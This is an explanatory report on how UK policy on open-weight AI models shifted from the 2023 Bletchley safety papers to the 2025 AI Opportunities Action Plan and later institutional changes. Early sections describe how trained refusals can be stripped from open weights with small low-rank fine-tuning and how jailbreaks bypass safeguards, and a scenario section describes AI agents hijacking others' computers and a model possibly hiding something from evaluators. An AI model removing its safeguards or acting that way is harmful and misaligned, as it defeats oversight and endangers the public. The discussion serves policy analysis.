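# The fading of frontier security concerns in UK AI policy, from Bletchley to the AI Opportunities Action Plan

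## What is an open-weight model, and who decides British policy on it?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and people can use it only through the developer's service. British policy on open models has shifted quickly. In November 2023, when Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the government warned that open release could spread dangerous capabilities. In January 2025 it published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a growth programme by the technology investor Matt Clifford that supported open models. Meanwhile, a promised law on "frontier AI", the government's term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, was repeatedly delayed. By late 2026 the prime minister was warning MPs of a tipping point. In between,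 the concern about security may have disappeared or moved to parts of government that publish less.

### Weights, and what changes when a developer publishes them

A language model is a very long calculation. It takes in text as numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, layer after layer, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The core step within a layer is y = Wx, where x is the list of numbers coming in, W is a grid of weights and y is the list going out. Before training, the weights are random. Training repeatedly makes small changes to them until the model predicts its training text well, and later until it gives the sort of answers its developer prefers.

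What comes out of all this is a file. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Users often squeeze each weight into half a byte and get the file down to 35. Training a frontier model is enormously expensive and running one copy of it is not, so a developer that publishes the weights gives away the product of the expensive step. (Strictly, "open source" asks for more, including the training code and a proper account of the data. British documents often use the phrase when they mean only the weights.)

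Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot recall them. If a closed model turns out to have a dangerous flaw, its developer can patch it or switch it off the same day. The developer of an open-weight model can take down its own download page and release a better version, but existing copies keep working and nobody has to update.

Open weights also weaken safeguards. Some safeguards are filters, separate programs that check what goes into and comes out of the model, and a person running a private copy can leave them out. Others are refusals that the developer has trained into the weights, and further training can remove them. The common shortcut leaves a grid of weights, W, unchanged and adds a small correction, giving W + BA, where B and A are two thin grids. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights. A correction of rank 8 (B is 8 columns wide and A is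 8 rows deep) holds 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. Removing refusals therefore takes modest hardware and, in published experiments, sometimes only a few hundred examples. Developers can make the job harder by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, though someone who has the material can try to train it back in.

The developer also can't see what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers. The operator of a closed model can notice an account that repeatedly asks for malware, ban it and call the police.

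Closed models can be misused too. Users often get around their refusals with prompts, and anyone who steals the weights has the same control over the model as someone who downloads an open one. But the developer can usually fix a closed model after a problem is found.

### The case for openness

Researchers who hold the weights can examine the model's internal workings as it runs, rerun an experiment on the same version two years later, and check a developer's claims without asking its permission. Businesses pay the developer no fee per query, and hosting companies compete to run the model cheaply. A hospital can run the model on its own machines, so patient records never leave the building.

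Another argument, which has gained weight in Europe, is independence from foreign suppliers. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*, linked French and German calls for less reliance on Silicon Valley to Washington's willingness to cut off foreign access to the best models. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) made a milder version of the argument in April 2026. In *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, defined AI sovereignty as reducing over-dependence and building resilience in national priorities, and said that Britain would keep using the best technology and welcoming foreign investment.

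An open model only partly addresses that concern. A British hospital that downloads a Chinese or American model can keep its copy for ever, but others still decide on the next version and control the supply of chips needed to run the model. Nobody can take the copy back, which lets the hospital rely on it but also worries security officials.

### Marginal risk

Much of the argument is about marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. Suppose a gang sends emails that pretend to be from a bank, and 100 people a month lose money to it. If someone releases a model that writes more convincing emails and the number rises to 104, the marginal risk is the extra 4 victims a month. The release might add nothing if the gang could already get equally good emails from a closed chatbot by pretending to run a staff training exercise.

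The definition is easy to accept but hard to apply, because the result depends on whether the baseline includes open models that are already out. If it does, ten releases in a row could each add 4 victims and look minor, while the monthly total climbs from 100 to 140. If it does not, a developer takes the blame for harm that would have happened anyway. The estimate also has to account for defensive uses, since the bank may use the same model to catch fake emails. And it has to hold for longer than usual, because people will combine a published model with tools that do not exist at release, and the developer cannot revisit the decision when they do.

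### Who can compel a developer, and who can only advise

As of late November 2026, no British body had a general power to make a developer submit a model for testing, hold back its weights or withdraw it. Parliament could create that power by passing a law. Without such a law, the British state can only offer advice, issue invitations and use some legal powers designed for other purposes.

DSIT led on AI policy from 2023 until July 2026. Its ministers could set strategy, spend money and bring bills to Parliament, but they could only persuade developers, not compel them. Its technical arm was the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023 and renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. AISI examines models for dangerous capabilities with the developers' consent, before release where possible. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister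 says* (2026) mentions agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others. AISI is well funded for a body of its kind. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the annual budget of its American counterpart at about $10 million, roughly an eighth of AISI's, and AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports a further £120 million for AISI in October 2026.

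The money pays for expertise but gives AISI no authority over anyone. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with evaluation even after his warning to MPs. AISI can download and test an open model without anybody's agreement once the weights are public, but by then a bad result cannot stop the release.

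Several other bodies supply knowledge but cannot give orders to developers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, publishes guidance and warnings about cyber threats. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, which announced AISI's new name, calls the NCSC the "national technical authority" for cyber security, including AI, but the role is advisory. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, works with AISI on assessing frontier models. The Government Office for Science, under the government's chief scientific adviser, brings evidence to ministers.

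The Home Office comes closer to being able to compel, because it is responsible for policing and much of the criminal law. The same announcement set up a joint team with AISI on criminal misuse and referred to plans to outlaw the possession of AI tools optimised to make images of child sexual abuse. People could be imprisoned under such a law, but it would cover only tools tuned for the crime and would not affect the publisher of a general-purpose model.

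Parliament's select committees can call witnesses, ask for papers and publish reports that the government is expected to answer. They cannot tell a company what to release, and they have little power to make an executive in California or Hangzhou appear before them. They can, however, get explanations on the record. In September 2026, for instance, the Commons committee that had scrutinised DSIT published a letter from three ministers about the department's break-up and questioned outside experts on it (Science and Technology Committee, *Machinery of government changes*, 2026).

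Some binding powers affect AI companies indirectly. The Investment Security Unit screens deals under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, as Mondaq's *UK Government Department DBT Renamed DBIST And Assumes Wider Responsibilities* (2026) explains. That power concerns who acquires a company or its assets, and has little to do with what the company publishes. The Information Commissioner can act over personal data, and Ofcom over online safety. Britain's main cyber security rules, the Network and Information Systems Regulations of 2018, bind operators of essential services in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, plus some digital service providers, according to the Commons debate carried by Westminster Brief. These rules cover a power station, but they don't cover an AI developer merely because it made a model the station uses.

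That last point may change. On 12 November 2025 the government introduced a bill to update the rules, and by September 2026 it had reached committee in the House of Lords (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). On 19 October the government proposed an amendment on AI incidents, with the detail to follow in secondary legislation after consultation (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Commentators disagree about how far the amendment goes. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, sees broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and to require testing, and suggests that open-weight developers could be in scope as critical suppliers. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a narrower power to gather information after somebody loses oversight or control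 of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself). Both are opinion pieces, and Miller's company sells protection against badly behaved agents. MPs were still debating the bill in late November, and on either reading much would depend on regulations that ministers had not yet written.

The departments responsible also changed when Burnham took office on 20 July 2026 and dissolved DSIT. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), dated two days later, AI strategy and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, science and innovation to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and online safety and telecoms to the culture department. Early coverage, including ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*, had described the whole department as merging into the business department. 10 Downing Street's *Ministerial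 Appointments* (2026) lists Louise Haigh as the minister in charge of the Cabinet Office. AISI is now closer to the prime minister but still has no legal power over developers.

### Why London's reach is short

Most of the companies that any British rule would have to reach are based abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American parent. The best-known open-weight language models have come from Meta in the United States, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and Mistral in France. Stability AI, which is based in London and known for open image generators, is a partial exception. Kendall (2026), in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, said that five companies control 70 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, up from around 60 per cent a year earlier. Reuters places all five in the United States.

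In September 2026 Politico, citing anonymous sources, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. AISI confirmed in a letter that month that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. By 12 October, after weeks of talks with Washington and the companies, Britain had secured access to the latest models, according to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. ANI's *Build machines that serve us* recounts the episode. If Politico's report is right, AISI's early access to closed models depends on the goodwill of the American government as well as the developer's.

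In the same speech, Narayan said that much of the technology that will shape British security "is being developed outside this country", and he appealed to developers not to release any system whose risks they could not control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society, replied in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that his package contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers. She said this about a week before the government tabled its amendment.

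Britain has some leverage over companies that want British customers, but using it can lead them to delay or withhold their models. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, against 11 per cent in the EU. Britain has even less leverage over open-weight models. A regulator can at least ask the provider of a closed model to refuse British customers, but once a developer in another country has posted its weights, anyone in Britain can download them from any site that still has a copy.

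### Dates and office-holders

| Date | Prime minister | Technology secretary | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Rishi Sunak | Michelle Donelan | AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park; launch of the AI Safety Institute |
| 5 July 2024 | Keir Starmer | Peter Kyle | Labour government takes office |
| 17 July 2024 | Keir Starmer | Peter Kyle | King's Speech promises to seek legislation on the most powerful AI models |
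| 13 January 2025 | Keir Starmer | Peter Kyle | AI Opportunities Action Plan and government response |
| 14 February 2025 | Keir Starmer | Peter Kyle | AISI becomes the AI Security Institute |
| 5 September 2025 | Keir Starmer | Liz Kendall | Kendall replaces Kyle |
| 12 November 2025 | Keir Starmer | Liz Kendall | Cyber Security and Resilience Bill enters the Commons |
| 28 April 2026 | Keir Starmer | Liz Kendall | Kendall's speech on AI sovereignty |
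| 20 July 2026 | Andy Burnham | Post abolished | Narayan becomes first AI minister to attend Cabinet |
| 22 July 2026 | Andy Burnham | None | Announcement of AISI's move to the Cabinet Office |
| 19 October 2026 | Andy Burnham | None | Government tables AI amendment to the cyber bill |
| 24 October 2026 | Andy Burnham | None | Announcement of a further £120 million for AISI |
| 30 November 2026 | Andy Burnham | None | Burnham warns MPs of an AI tipping point and announces an AI Cabinet committee |
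| December 2026 | Andy Burnham | None | – |

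## What did the government warn about open release in 2023?

In the autumn of 2023, British officials warned in several papers that openly released models could help people cause harm they otherwise couldn't. They did not propose banning open release. Their firmest advice, which was optional, was that developers should deploy a powerful model in a way they could reverse before releasing it openly.

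### Who wrote the papers, and from what

In the week before the Bletchley summit, the government published a three-part report. The main part, *Frontier AI*, is a discussion paper by UK government officials, based largely on published research. Eight outside experts commented on it, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who had called for caution, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist better known for doubting the grander claims about AI. Commenting did not mean that they endorsed its conclusions. Officials said that they had concentrated on the evidence for risks, and that some experts thought those risks were overstated.

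The Government Office for Science wrote the second part, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, between April and September 2023, after reading the literature and consulting more than 50 experts. The acknowledgements list officials from GCHQ, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency, so the security side of government contributed. They also list seven people from Google DeepMind and one from Stability AI, but nobody from Meta, then the best-known publisher of open language models.

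The third part of the report, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, names no author. The press release for the whole report, the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, publicised the use of intelligence assessments, and Annex B lists them among its sources, along with research, expert opinion and "open source" (an intelligence term for publicly available information, unrelated to open-source models). But the annex does not link particular judgements to particular sources, so nobody outside government can tell whether its statements about open models rest on secret reporting or on public papers.

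A fourth document, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), followed on 27 October and sets out possible safety practices for the few companies at the frontier. Six of them (Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) published their own safety policies alongside it, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

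The discussion paper, Annex A and the menu for developers all carry notices that they are not government policy. Officials often attach such notices to research. The notices don't make the warnings insincere, but they do mean that no minister had promised to act on them.

### What officials thought open release changed

The UK government discussion paper gives the clearest account. It compares open release with access through an application programming interface (API), which lets users send requests to a model on the developer's computers and get answers back. The paper says that open release is permanent, that it lets users remove safety features cheaply, and that it makes private use hard to detect, while an API keeps the developer in control.

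Yet the same passage calls open release "essential for innovation" and for wider research, including research into AI safety. It also identifies two weaknesses in the closed approach. The first is that users can extract some of a closed model's abilities from its answers. Researchers had used responses from GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the original ChatGPT, to train an open model called Alpaca, which lacked GPT-3.5's safety features. The second is that using a model through an API may take less skill and equipment than installing and running an open one, which could make misuse easier.

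Officials also worried that an employee or a foreign intelligence service might steal model weights that a developer intended to keep private. They thought frontier companies needed to invest much more in security to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

The paper also says that models often turn out to be more capable than their tests suggested. People find better prompts, connect the model to a web browser, or write a "scaffold", a program that makes the model plan a task and carry it out in steps. None of this needs much computing power, so many people can do it if they have easy access to a trained model. Officials didn't connect this point to open models, where it matters a good deal because a test on the day of release may understate what the model can do a year later, when the developer can no longer reverse the release.

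The UK government's Annex A calls open models a "qualitatively different challenge". Wider access raises the risk of misuse and greatly increases the number of people any regulation would have to cover. A regulator worried about five closed models can contact the five companies responsible for them, but it isn't obvious whom to contact if thousands of people have modified copies of an open model.

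Annex A then gives the advantages of open release. More people can look for faults and biases, and users can adapt a model to their own needs. A market with a few closed models would offer fewer opportunities for misuse, but a single undetected flaw could spread through every product built on one of them, and the few companies that controlled the models might gain too much influence over their own regulation. The Government Office for Science did not say which of these considerations mattered more.

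### How far behind open models would stay

The UK government's Annex B offered some reassurance by forecasting that open models, which had mostly lagged behind the frontier, would improve but were highly unlikely to be more capable than the leading commercial models by 2025. According to Annex A, most of its experts agreed, because academics and volunteers could not afford the computing power. The discussion paper estimated that developing the most capable models cost tens of millions of pounds and would soon cost hundreds of millions or even billions.

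Meta was an exception because it could afford to compete and was releasing increasingly large open models, most recently Llama 2. Annex A names Meta among the companies likely to build frontier models in the near future, so it was foreseeable that a frontier developer might also release its models openly.

The forecast that open models would lag behind closed ones has held, at least on cyber tasks. AISI has since found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on these tasks as closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. None of the 2023 papers estimated how long the lag would be, though a shorter lag is less reassuring. Because the frontier keeps advancing, a model can be behind it and still be harmful. With a six-month lag, an ability that alarms the testers of a closed model in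 January is available to download in an open model in July.

The government's definitions made this easy to miss. A diagram in the discussion paper puts frontier models and narrow systems with dangerous capabilities within the summit's scope, and "sub-frontier foundation models" outside it. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can adapt.) Most open models of the time fell outside the scope under that definition. The boundary depended on how a model compared with the best one available, so a model could drop out of scope when a rival overtook it, even though it was no less dangerous.

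### Which harms worried them, and how confident they were

Annex B is the easiest of the papers to interpret because it uses the government's "probability yardstick", which ties certain words to numerical ranges. The table lists its judgements that bear most on open models and their misuse.

| Judgement in Annex B | Wording | Probability on the yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Open models will improve | Almost certainly | 95–100% |
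| Open models will be more capable than leading commercial ones by 2025 | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Generative AI will keep lowering barriers for less sophisticated attackers | Almost certainly | 95–100% |
| Criminals will adopt it as fast as the general population | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Criminal use will make scams, fraud and ransomware more frequent and sophisticated | Highly likely | 80–90% |
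| Generative AI will fully automate computer hacking by 2025 | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| The need for physical supplies will still hinder sophisticated terrorist attacks | Almost certainly | 95–100% |

The paper comes closest to warning about open release when it states that the spread of open models has "global safety and security implications", especially where a lack of effective safeguards could allow malicious use. The table omits this statement because it has no probability. The paper treats it as nearly certain that generative AI would help unskilled attackers, but it does not estimate how much of that help would come from open models and how much from closed models that someone had tricked into helping. Anyone deciding on open release would want that estimate, which is the marginal risk described earlier.

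In the short term, officials worried most about cyber attacks and fraud. Annex B ranks digital risks as the most likely and most damaging up to 2025. In the UK government discussion paper, officials described attackers using AI to gather information on a target, imitate the voice of someone the target trusted and write convincing emails. They also thought existing models gave attackers only limited help because the models often invented things. Defenders would have AI too, and officials did not know which side would eventually gain more, although they thought defence might lag for a while.

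Models could soon give more than limited help with cyber attacks. According to AISI, they could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks 9 per cent of the time in late 2023 and 50 per cent of the time by the time of its later Frontier AI Trends Report. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete tasks meant for experts with more than ten years' experience. These results concern AI models in general, so they support the 2023 warning about cyber attack more directly than the one about open release.

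The papers are more tentative about biological and chemical weapons. Models could explain laboratory work and help to fix failed experiments, but the experts officials consulted disagreed about the size of the danger. Officials also admitted that nobody knew whether the models added anything to an ordinary web search, because studies had not yet compared the two. If 20 volunteers with a chatbot produce a workable plan for a dangerous experiment, researchers can't tell how much the chatbot helped unless they also test 20 volunteers who have only a search engine.

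The discussion paper's most specific concern about openness and biology is biological design tools, which are narrower than general-purpose models and help scientists design proteins and other biological agents. Developers often make these tools open source, which makes safeguards hard to apply, and a general-purpose model could help a less skilled person use them. A rule about the weights of large language models would leave these tools on the internet. Annex B adds that anyone planning a weapon would still need materials, equipment and practical laboratory skills, though it describes these barriers as falling.

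The most disputed harm was loss of control, in which people might hand too many decisions to AI systems, or a system might work to increase its own influence. Officials reported that many experts considered this very unlikely, that others feared a permanent catastrophe, and that no existing system could yet survive and copy itself across the internet unaided. Annex A notes that many experts thought a threat to human existence highly unlikely, but finds too little evidence to rule one out. Officials linked loss of control to open release only indirectly. The discussion paper mentions that a malicious person might remove safeguards or give a system the goal of preserving itself, but does not explicitly say that open weights would make both easier, as they would.

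### The scenario in which open models go wrong

The first of Annex A's five scenarios for 2030, "Unpredictable advanced AI", is about open models. In it, the big laboratories spend the 2020s building larger systems, but a shortage of chips holds them back. Some well-known developers dislike the concentration of power in a few companies and leave to join the open-source community, which has been working on systems that need less computing power and data. Late in the decade, these developers combine several AI systems and ordinary software tools into agents that can plan and finish complex tasks with little supervision.

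They release the agents with few safety measures. Most users try to be careful, but the agents pursue their goals at the expense of everything else, sometimes hijacking other people's data and computers. Within weeks a small number of people cause serious damage, some by accident and some on purpose. Cyber attacks on infrastructure and public services become more frequent and severe. By 2030 the intelligence services are beginning to learn of terrorist groups trying to use the tools to develop biological weapons.

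The agents also bring benefits in the story, as academics use them to make a series of rapid discoveries and small companies with skilled staff overtake established ones. The policy problems listed at the end include how to hold open-source developers to account across borders and whether the authorities can keep up with the attacks. According to a further note, the benefits could be large but safety has to come first.

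The Government Office for Science presented the scenarios as plausible, not as predictions, and gave them no probabilities. It deliberately left out new government action and any largely benign future, because it wanted policymakers to test their ideas against difficult cases. The harm in the scenario is therefore not evidence that open release will lead to harm.

In the scenario, open-source developers get ahead by finding a cheaper method, not because anyone publishes the weights of a big laboratory's best model. The annex treats the discovery of such a method as a real uncertainty, though most of its experts did not expect it. Restricting what Meta or Google could publish might therefore have done little to prevent this outcome.

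In the other scenarios, the danger comes less from open models. In "AI 'Wild West'", open-source developers are one group among many suppliers, and criminals use moderately capable systems for fraud and voice cloning on a scale that overwhelms the authorities. In "Advanced AI on a knife edge", the danger comes from a closed model. A large company launches what it calls artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at most intellectual work. The company keeps the weights private and the system passes the agreed checks, but evaluators still can't be sure it isn't hiding something. Open models are far behind in this scenario, which is the annex's most alarming account of loss of control.

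### Did anyone propose a restriction?

Much of what the 2023 papers say about open models is descriptive. They note, for example, that a developer cannot recall an open model, which even someone who strongly favours openness can accept. Annex B goes further and warns that the spread of open models has consequences for global security. None of the papers proposes restricting open release, for example by banning the publication of weights for models above a certain level of capability or by requiring developers to obtain a licence first.

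*Emerging processes* comes closest to a warning about open release in its section on "responsible capability scaling". Under this approach, a developer assesses a model's risks, decides in advance how much risk it will accept, and commits to specific protections at each risk level. If the model reaches a level before the protections are ready, the developer pauses. The section lists stages of deployment in roughly increasing order of exposure, from internal use through a public API to giving the model tools or internet access. The last stage is "irreversible deployment", with open-sourcing as the example. The section advises developers to release models in small or reversible ways before large or irreversible ones.

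For example, a company might decide not to release any model that gives a beginner substantial help with breaking into a corporate network. It would try a new model with its own staff, then offer it through an API, where it could see what customers attempted. After six months, having found some misuse and fixed what it could, it would reassess the remaining risk and publish the weights if that risk was below its limit. Following the UK government's advice would delay open release in this case, and might prevent it if the remaining risk were higher. But the company would set the limit itself, and no official could overrule its decision.

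The advice also directly tells developers to consider the risks of open-sourcing. The next sentence says that open models bring significant benefits to researchers, including safety researchers, and that these benefits may sometimes outweigh the risks.

Officials also suggested that outside evaluators should be able to train a model further and examine a version without its safety features, since users might do the same to a model that had been leaked, stolen or openly released. Testing only the version that refuses harmful requests doesn't show how the model behaves after such changes.

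Most of the measures recommended for dealing with misuse after release depend on the developer providing the model through an API. Officials acknowledged that many of these methods were unavailable to publishers of open models, who could still try to enforce their licences. They suggested that open access to low-risk models might improve safety by exposing them to more scrutiny, and left the harder methods for "higher-risk" ones. They did not say where low risk ended, which a law on open release would have had to define.

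The advice leaned towards restriction, since some models would probably have stayed closed for longer if every frontier company had followed all of it. But the government stated that it was not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies, and it invited companies to judge what applied to them. Annex A lists some possible measures that are more compulsory, including reports on the training of large models and required safety assessments. A future law could have applied these to open developers along with everyone else, but the annex does not recommend them as policy or single out the publication of weights.

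### The argument for growth was already there

When the security papers appeared, the government had already committed itself to light regulation. Its white paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, left AI to existing regulators, who were to apply common principles, at first without new legislation. Seven months later, *Emerging processes* still described innovation as central to the British approach and said safety measures should be proportionate to a model's capabilities. CIR Magazine's *Report warns AI could worsen cyber threat* covered the three-part report alongside the government's assurance that it would not "rush to regulate".

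The Competition and Markets Authority, the part of government that enforces competition law, had a reason to like open models. Anyone can build on them, so a new company doesn't have to buy access from a dominant rival. The authority published a review of foundation models in September 2023, and its guiding principles included a lasting variety of business models, both open and closed. Security officials worry about the same freedom because some people will misuse it.

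The discussion paper reproduces that review's diagram of the industry, which shows the release of trained weights as one form of deployment, next to controlled access through an API. It also raises the review's concern about market concentration. High costs favoured companies that were already large, and a company's early lead might grow as it collected data from its users. Less competition could mean less innovation and less choice, and the paper lists market concentration among the conditions that could make other AI risks worse.

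Even Annex B makes an argument for adoption. Unusually for a threat assessment, its conclusions warn that poor understanding of the technology might cause disproportionate public anxiety, and that Britain would then miss out on some of the benefits. The growth argument was not new in 2025, though it had a larger place in policy by then.

### What the summit added

On the first day of the summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. It expresses particular concern about cyber security and biotechnology, and places a strong responsibility for safety on the developers of frontier models. It does not mention open models or the publication of weights, so countries could agree on the danger without agreeing on who should be allowed to download models, and a government could later promote open models without breaching the declaration.

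The government also set up AISI. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave it the job of evaluating advanced models, doing basic safety research and sharing information, but not of regulating. Its remit covered both open models and those that developers kept behind access controls, which made it one of the few places where the government's concern about open release led to continuing work.

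At Bletchley, governments and leading companies also reached an agreement on testing, which AISI later credited for the companies' engagement with its pre-release testing of models. AISI's early tests made the contrast between open and closed release less clear. It found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, could bypass the safeguards built into the models it examined, so a malicious user might not need the weights to misuse a model.

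## What does the AI Opportunities Action Plan say about open models and about risk?

Matt Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, recommends open-source software for government but does not mention open-weight models. It calls on ministers to expand AISI and to settle quickly how they will regulate frontier models. It does not discuss what criminals or hostile states might do with AI, open or closed. Officials gave open models practical support later, as they carried out the plan.

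### The commission and the reply

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, commissioned the plan in July 2024, within days of Labour's election victory. Clifford wrote it in the first person, and the government published it on 13 January 2025 as an independent report. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) therefore contains one adviser's recommendations. Ministers made their own promises in a separate paper published the same day, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025).

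Clifford made 50 recommendations in three parts. The first covered the computing power, data, skilled people and helpful regulation that the industry needs, and the second covered the use of AI by public services and businesses. In the third, he argued that Britain should have "national champions", its own companies at the frontier. According to the UK government's press release *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025), ministers would take forward all 50, and Clifford would advise the prime minister on AI opportunities.

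The detailed response was slightly more guarded. Ministers agreed to 47 recommendations and partly agreed to two, one on a licensed collection of British media for training AI and one on visas for graduates of leading universities. They responded to the remaining recommendation, on copyright, by saying they had launched a consultation.

Clifford described his case as an asymmetric bet, because investing too little was much riskier than investing too much. He expected AI to keep improving rapidly, in which case others would decide the future of science and work in any country without AI companies of its own. Even if progress slowed, he argued, Britain would still gain from using today's systems and from having better computers and more trained people.

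The losses on both sides of that comparison are mostly economic and political. Clifford did not count the harm that more capable models might do in the wrong hands, which officials had spent much of 2023 trying to assess. The reason for urgency had also changed. In a written statement to Parliament, the UK government said that Britain had "a narrow window" to secure its stake in AI and must act "before it is too late", by which it meant too late to benefit.

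### Open source in the plan

Clifford raised open source in three recommendations, all about how government should adopt AI. Ministers added a further commitment in response to his request for quick wins.

| Recommendation | What Clifford asked for | What ministers promised |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | A framework for deciding whether to build AI, buy it or run a competition, with support "where appropriate" for open-source solutions that other organisations could adopt | The framework, by summer 2025, with no mention of open source |
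| 42 | Mandatory interoperability, reusable code and open-sourcing, with the code base opened "where possible" | Open-source code "whenever appropriate", in line with the Technology Code of Practice |
| 45 | A single AI Knowledge Hub for guidance, results, case studies and open-source solutions | A pilot of the hub, by summer 2025 |
| 46 | A series of quick wins, identified within three months | Among other things, to expand and open-source one or two public-sector AI tools then in pilot |

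Departments kept a good deal of discretion under Recommendation 42, because Clifford qualified it with "where possible" and ministers tied it to a code of practice. It sounds like the firmest of these recommendations because it begins with "mandating".

All four commitments concern software that the government writes or pays for. Suppose a council builds a tool that summarises objections to planning applications. Its code collects the objections, sends them to a language model and displays the summaries. If the council publishes that code, a neighbouring council can reuse it instead of writing its own. The model might be an open one on the council's own server or a closed one reached over the internet. Either way, the council releases no model weights, and a criminal gains very little from the code.

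Clifford also wanted the state to become a better customer for start-ups, with faster tenders and small early contracts, but he did not ask public buyers to prefer open models. He recommended that public computing facilities use several chip providers to avoid dependence on a single supplier. He did not extend this argument to open models, although a department that holds a model's weights can change its hosting company without changing the model. He also recommended a shared set of AI tools that could handle tens or hundreds of millions of interactions with citizens, but left the choice between open and closed models to whoever built it.

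### Safety, AISI and regulation

In his foreword, Kyle presented Britain as having already led on AI safety and able to do as well at exploiting AI's opportunities. Clifford similarly listed AISI and a "proportionate, flexible" approach to regulation among the country's strengths, alongside its researchers and start-ups, and called these strengths prerequisites for the rest of the plan.

The AI Opportunities Action Plan discusses risk most directly in its section on regulation. It says government must protect citizens from AI's most significant risks and foster public trust, particularly with the interests of marginalised groups in mind, but must do so "without blocking the path towards AI's transformative potential". It does not say what the most significant risks are.

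Recommendation 23 matters most for frontier security. In it, Clifford asked the government to continue funding and expanding AISI, including its research on model testing, the foundations of safety and society's resilience. He also called it essential to clarify quickly how ministers would regulate frontier models. He said any such regulation should treat preserving the capability, trust and collaboration that AISI had built up as a top priority. He did not explain further, but AISI relied on companies to volunteer their models for testing, and they might cooperate less with a body that could punish them.

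Ministers agreed and said they intended to put AISI on a statutory footing. They said DSIT would settle AISI's funding in coming spending reviews and consult on a law to deal with "critical risks" from the next generation of the most powerful models. According to the response, the law would protect citizens and also help growth by giving companies certainty. The response made no separate provision for models whose developers publish the weights.

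Several other recommendations touch on safety or security:

- Recommendation 5 asks the government to reduce the security risks of AI infrastructure, such as data centres, and to work with the intelligence agencies.
- Recommendation 20 proposes headhunting top researchers, some of them for AISI.
- Recommendation 26 would have departments ask regulators to encourage safe innovation.
- Recommendation 29 supports "assurance", meaning tools and services that check whether an AI system works as its supplier claims, along with more grants from AISI for safety research.

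Ministers agreed to all four recommendations, which cover protecting computers from attackers, protecting customers from faulty products, and funding research. None of them deals with what a developer may release.

Clifford made bolder proposals for removing regulatory obstacles. He wanted every regulator to report publicly each year on how it had helped AI-driven innovation and growth. If regulators still lacked the incentive to support innovation, he suggested that the government consider a central body with a higher tolerance for risk. This body could have the legal power to license trials of AI products, overriding a sector's rules and accepting liability for what went wrong. Ministers agreed only to have departments request reports from regulators with significant AI activities, and did not mention the central body in their reply. Within a year, though, they had called for evidence on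 an "AI Growth Lab" to supervise the use of products that existing regulation hindered.

### Did the plan leave out "safety", "harm" and "threat"?

When ministers renamed AISI in February 2025, Jennings-Trace reported in the TechRadar article *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* that the "Plan for Change", released that January, did not use the words "harm", "safety" or "threat". She credited the observation to TechCrunch.

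The document Jennings-Trace described can't have been the real *Plan for Change*, which the UK government published on 5 December 2024 to set milestones for the whole government. Jennings-Trace mentioned Growth Zones, the use of public data to train models, and AI "mainlined into the veins" of public services. These details closely match the press release that accompanied the Action Plan, including the phrase about veins, which Clifford did not use. The press release also refers repeatedly to the *Plan for Change*, which probably caused the confusion.

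The claim is nearly right about the UK government's press release. Ministers and officials used none of the three words in their own passages, though they promised to unlock public data "safely". The word "safety" appears further down, in a quotation from an executive at the software company Salesforce.

The claim is wrong when applied to the Action Plan. The table's count covers the main text, including the foreword and headings but not the footnotes.

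| Word | Times used | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 14 | AISI's name, safety research and Britain's influence |
| Harm | 0 | – |
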